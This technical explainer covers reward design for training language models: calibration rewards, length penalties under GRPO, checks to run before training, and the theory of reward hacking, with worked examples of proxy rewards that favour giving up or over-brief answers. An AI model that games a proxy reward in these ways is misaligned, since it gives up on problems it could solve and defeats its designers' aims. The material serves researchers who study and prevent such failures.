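With the logarithmic score, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns a higher average reward than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. A larger weight λ on correctness narrows the range where this happens but can't eliminate it, because the average reward still falls as the chance of success p rises from 0 to 1/(1 + exp(λ)). Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough weight keeps the right order for bounded scores such as Brier's, but not for the logarithmic score.

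After training on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only for correctness. Accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% against 63.0%). With training on mathematics, the error was 0.10 against 0.26, and accuracy was 72.7% against 72.9%. The model trained on multi-paragraph questions still had an error of 0.21 on six datasets it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.46 after training for correctness alone.

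The added term also changes how much each question counts. If the stated confidence matches the model's success rate p on a question, expected reward rises at a rate of 2p as p increases, so a small improvement at 90% adds nine times as much reward as the same improvement at 10%. The order of answers to any one question stays the same, but a model that has to trade one question off against another would favour the easier one.

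Damani and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Normalizing the two rewards separately, as GDPO does, would undo the guarantee. Suppose every answer in a group states a confidence of 30%. Right answers get 1 for correctness and −0.49 for confidence, for a total of 0.51. Wrong answers get 0 and −0.09, for a total of −0.09. The right answers have the higher total, but the wrong answers have the higher confidence reward. If the two rewards are normalized separately and given equal weights, they cancel exactly. Every advantage in the group is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the difference between right and wrong answers.

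## How can a reward transformation be checked before training?

A designer can find many of the faults described so far without training anything. The easiest checks need only arithmetic, others need sampled answers, and the most laborious need people to rank whole runs. The reward being checked might, for example, give 1 for a correct answer and subtract 0.001 for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a penalty proportional to length as the conventional way to make reasoning models briefer.

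### Break-even points

If a correct answer earns 1 and each token incurs a penalty of 0.001, a correct 1,000-token answer gets a reward of 0, the same as an empty response. Another 100 tokens of reasoning increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

Whether that is sensible depends on how long the answers are. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B twice with a reward that gave correct answers a bonus for being short. The runs differed only in their random starting conditions but ended very differently. The table gives each model's accuracy and average answer length on a mathematics benchmark, and the average score it would get under the example reward.

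| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Average example reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 | −4.665 |
| After the first run | 84.4% | 2,255 | −1.411 |
| After the second run | 59.6% | 591 | 0.005 |
| Giving up at once | 0% | about 0 | 0 |

The example reward ranks the three real models in reverse order of accuracy. Giving up scores higher than two of them and nearly ties with the third. Maximizing this reward would produce a model that attempts only the problems it can solve in a few hundred tokens.

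The model from the first run scores highest only if the penalty per token is between about 0.000013 and 0.00015. A designer who prefers that model would therefore need to divide the current penalty by at least seven.

Like the driving audit by Knox and colleagues, this check covers only the policies the designer thinks of comparing. It also assumes that the optimizer maximizes average reward, which GRPO doesn't quite do.

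### Changes that should make no difference

The next check needs a group of sampled answers. The designer changes the scores in a way that their meaning permits, recomputes the advantages and looks for differences. Here are four answers to one prompt, with GRPO's advantages:

| Answer | Reward r | Advantage | Advantage with 2r + 1 | Advantage with marks of −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 800 tokens | 0.2 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.49 |
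| Right, 1,500 tokens | −0.5 | −1.18 | −1.18 | 0.33 |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | −0.3 | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.99 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.83 |

Replacing r with 2r + 1 has no effect under GRPO, though it would double the advantages under Dr. GRPO. The last column instead changes the mark for wrong answers from 0 to −1. This moves the long correct answer from the lowest advantage in the group to a positive one, because it doubles the gap between right and wrong without changing the length penalty. The same change should be harmless when the reward is only pass/fail, since the marks can then be any two numbers in the right order. With a length penalty, the marks also determine the trade-off between correctness and brevity, so the designer has to choose them deliberately.

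In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their training method this way on answers that a language model had graded with rubrics. They replaced the rewards with 0.5r − 1, 2r + 1 and 3r − 2, and included the unchanged rewards as a control. The cosine similarity was at least 0.9997 between the old and new advantages, and at least 0.9995 between the old and new updates. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so it would also be 1 if every advantage had doubled, but a separate plot showed that the differences between the old and new advantages clustered around zero.

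For GRPO itself, this result follows from algebra, so the test mainly checks the software. For example, it would catch a fixed ceiling applied to the rewards before normalization.

A related test is to score the same answers twice. When Huang and colleagues did this with one grader, a change in a single score shifted the advantages of the whole group, because the answers share a mean and a standard deviation. Their method rejects groups that look vulnerable to such changes. The two sets of scores produced opposing updates for 11.8% of the groups it rejected and 3.5% of those it kept. The example reward doesn't have this problem, because a program that checks answers and counts tokens gives the same scores every time.

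A change that should make a difference is also worth testing. For example, cutting the penalty to 0.0001 per token should weaken the pressure to be brief only in groups that mix right and wrong answers, because GRPO cancels the size of the penalty when the answers are all right or all wrong.

None of these tests shows whether right answers get higher rewards than wrong ones. A reward of 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones would pass the 2r + 1 test.

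### Correct answers with negative advantages

The signs of the advantages are easy to check at the same time. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example in which, after a length penalty, three correct answers have rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and three wrong answers have rewards of 0. The third correct answer still scores higher than every wrong one, but the penalty lowers its advantage from 1 to about −0.2, so training makes that answer less likely.

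For the example reward, a short calculation shows when this happens. If a share p of the group is correct, the difference between a correct answer's reward and the group's average is

1 − p − 0.001 × (its length − the average length).

The advantage is therefore negative if the answer is more than 1,000(1 − p) tokens longer than average. When nine in ten answers are right, that threshold is 100 tokens.

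*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) recommends choosing a penalty that leaves a correct answer of average length with an advantage of at least zero. Requiring this of every correct answer would be too strict, because when nearly all the answers are correct, some must score below the group's average. But the weaker rule doesn't rule out any penalty under the example reward, because a correct answer of average length always scores 1 − p above the group's average, however large the penalty per token.

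### Spread on the current model's answers

With the same samples, the designer can measure how much the reward varies among the answers to each prompt, since a nearly flat reward can slow training. Measuring each part of the reward separately also helps. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, the correctness score has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the answers' lengths have a standard deviation of 1,500 tokens, a penalty of 0.001 per token has a standard deviation of 1.5. Assuming that length and correctness are unrelated, length then accounts for 90% of the reward's variance. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, it would account for only 8%.

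A large spread in rewards is not enough, because it can come from the wrong part of the reward. The measurement also goes out of date during training, because the correctness score varies less as the model's success rate on a prompt approaches 0% or 100%.

Lee and colleagues think that groups of wrong answers help explain why models trained with length penalties suddenly become too brief to reason. They tried adding a length penalty for wrong answers to their bonus for short correct ones. All three runs with this penalty collapsed, even when its weight was only a thirtieth of the bonus. But one of the two runs without the penalty also collapsed, so five runs are weak evidence about very small penalties. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.9, so they are wrong to argue that advantages can grow without limit as the lengths in a group become more alike.

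### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

People can rank complete runs, and the designer can then check whether the returns put them in the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure the agreement with a number they call the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. Let P be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q the number that they put in opposite orders. X pairs tie only in the ranking by return, and Y pairs tie only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is

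(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

This measure is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change it. Potential shaping doesn't change it either, as long as the runs in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states.

Suppose a person ranks the four answers in the table above by correctness first and brevity second. The example reward agrees with this ranking on four of the six pairs and disagrees on the other two, because it puts the long correct answer below both wrong ones. The coefficient is therefore (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. With a length penalty of 0.0001 per token, all six pairs agree and the coefficient is 1.

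A reward function can get a perfect coefficient on single runs and still trade outcomes off badly, because the coefficient uses only the order of the runs. Including gambles in the comparison can reveal this, as a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues shows. A safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A person would put these three in the same order, so the coefficient is 1. A policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an average return of 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. With this policy included, one of the six pairs disagrees and the coefficient drops to 0.67.

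The corrected length penalty has the same weakness, which no ranking of the four single answers could have revealed. At 0.0001 per token, a 5,500-token attempt loses 0.55 in reward, so giving up immediately earns a higher average reward on any problem where such an attempt succeeds less than 55% of the time.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. Participants repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water, using an expert's ranking of 12 runs as a guide. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when shown only the reward functions, and 93% when also shown the coefficients. The "expert" ranking was based on the same measure of success later used to judge the agents, so it was guaranteed to be correct. A real expert's ranking might be less reliable.

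*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, and this time a person had judged the runs. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient, and 20% otherwise. The groups had only six and five members, and results varied widely within each. Even with the coefficient, participants changed the weights 44 times on average.

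The check also needs enough comparisons. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write reward functions for a racing game and used the coefficient to discard poor ones before training. They found that the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict, clearly better than chance, which trained agents a judge would prefer. Their runs had collected at most 40, so they concluded that the filter had probably helped little. Ranking runs is more efficient than judging separate pairs, since a full ranking of 12 runs gives 66 pairwise comparisons.

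### Distances between reward functions

Sometimes a designer already has a trusted reward and wants to know how far a cheaper or learned one departs from it. Subtracting one from the other is misleading, because doubling every reward produces a large difference but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that ignore such harmless changes. They calculate them in three steps:

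1. Remove shaping. Pick any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and let V(s) be its average return from state s. Replace the reward for taking action a in state s with the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states s′. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping or S′-redistribution become identical.
2. Normalize. Divide the result by its overall size, for instance the square root of the sum of its squares, which removes any positive scaling.
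3. Compare. Measure the distance between the two normalized rewards, for instance as the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

When the task consists of a single answer and the fixed policy picks each of the four answers equally often, the first step subtracts the average reward and the second divides by twice the standard deviation. The result is half of GRPO's advantages. The distance between the rewards that penalize each token by 0.001 and by 0.0001 is then 1.22. Identical rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards 1.41, and opposite rewards 2.

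A distance of zero means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order. For other distances, Skalse and colleagues prove a bound on how much harm the substitute can do. Suppose policy B does at least as well as policy A under the substitute reward. Under the trusted reward, B's average return can then be lower than A's by at most

U × (best − worst) × distance,

where "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest average returns that any policy gets under the trusted reward. U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the two rewards. A second theorem gives a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant. It guarantees that for some pair of policies the loss is at least that large. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

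The designer also has to know U to get a usable guarantee. The loss cannexceed the difference between best and worst, so if U were 10, a distance above 0.1 would guarantee nothing.

Skalse and colleagues compared their STARC distances between rewards with two earlier distances, EPIC and DARD, on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. They measured how well each distance correlated with the actual loss from optimizing the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same formulas for size and distance. Summing absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

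Estimates from samples are less dependable. On a simulated robot arm, the distance between the original reward and a version with random potential shaping should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with an extra target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the original. The order is right, but anyone who saw only the 0.90 would have thought that shaping had changed the task. Measuring the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it is a good way to gauge the noise in an estimate.

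### Why agreement on samples isn't enough

Rankings and spreads describe sampled runs, but training then searches for runs with higher rewards, which may look unlike any of those sampled. To be safe however the search goes, a substitute reward must never put two policies in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises the average return under one and lowers it under the other.

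Their main theorem is that if policies may randomize freely, almost all pairs of rewards are hackable. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies in the same order and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same average return.

Mixing policies shows why. Suppose a model can answer correctly in 1,000 tokens, answer correctly in 3,000 tokens, or give up immediately. The training reward subtracts 0.0001 per token, but the designer's true objective subtracts 0.0002.

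| Policy | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Right, 3,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 |
| Right in 1,000 tokens 64% of the time, otherwise give up | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Both rewards rank the first three policies in the same order. But a mixture of the first and third matches the second, the long answer, at 78% under the training reward and at 50% under the true one. Any mixture between those percentages, such as 64%, is worse than the long answer under one reward and better under the other. Such conflicts are ruled out only if the break-even point for every policy is the same under both rewards, in which case both rank all policies identically.

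In tasks with many steps, tossing a coin once at the start isn't the same as tossing one at every step, so the full proof is more complicated. The result also holds when considering only policies close to the best one, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in each state.

The theorem doesn't apply when there are only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward then has at least one unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor constant, as long as the policies don't all behave alike. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, then among the eight possible sets of rooms, a less valuable set never earns more reward than a more valuable one. If the designer rewards only the attic, cleaning it earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms,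 which are together worth twice as much.

Even the safe reward fails once the robot is allowed to randomize. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise earns 0.5 under both the designer's reward and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 under the designer's reward but 1 under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it includes conflicts between two policies even when the loss in true reward is tiny or training would never reach either policy. They recommend validating a policy after training instead of trusting the reward, and limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimization.

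Training can also end in a policy that earns less of the reward it was trained on. In the two runs by Lee and colleagues, a correct answer earned between 1 and 1.3, and a wrong one earned nothing, apart from points for format. On the benchmark, the model from the first run would therefore average a reward of at least 0.84, and the collapsed model at most 0.78. Since both runs used the same reward, no check of the reward alone could have distinguished them. Their remedy is to monitor accuracy during training and weaken the bonus for brevity when accuracy drops. On the same benchmark, this cut token use by 62% while keeping accuracy close to the original model's.
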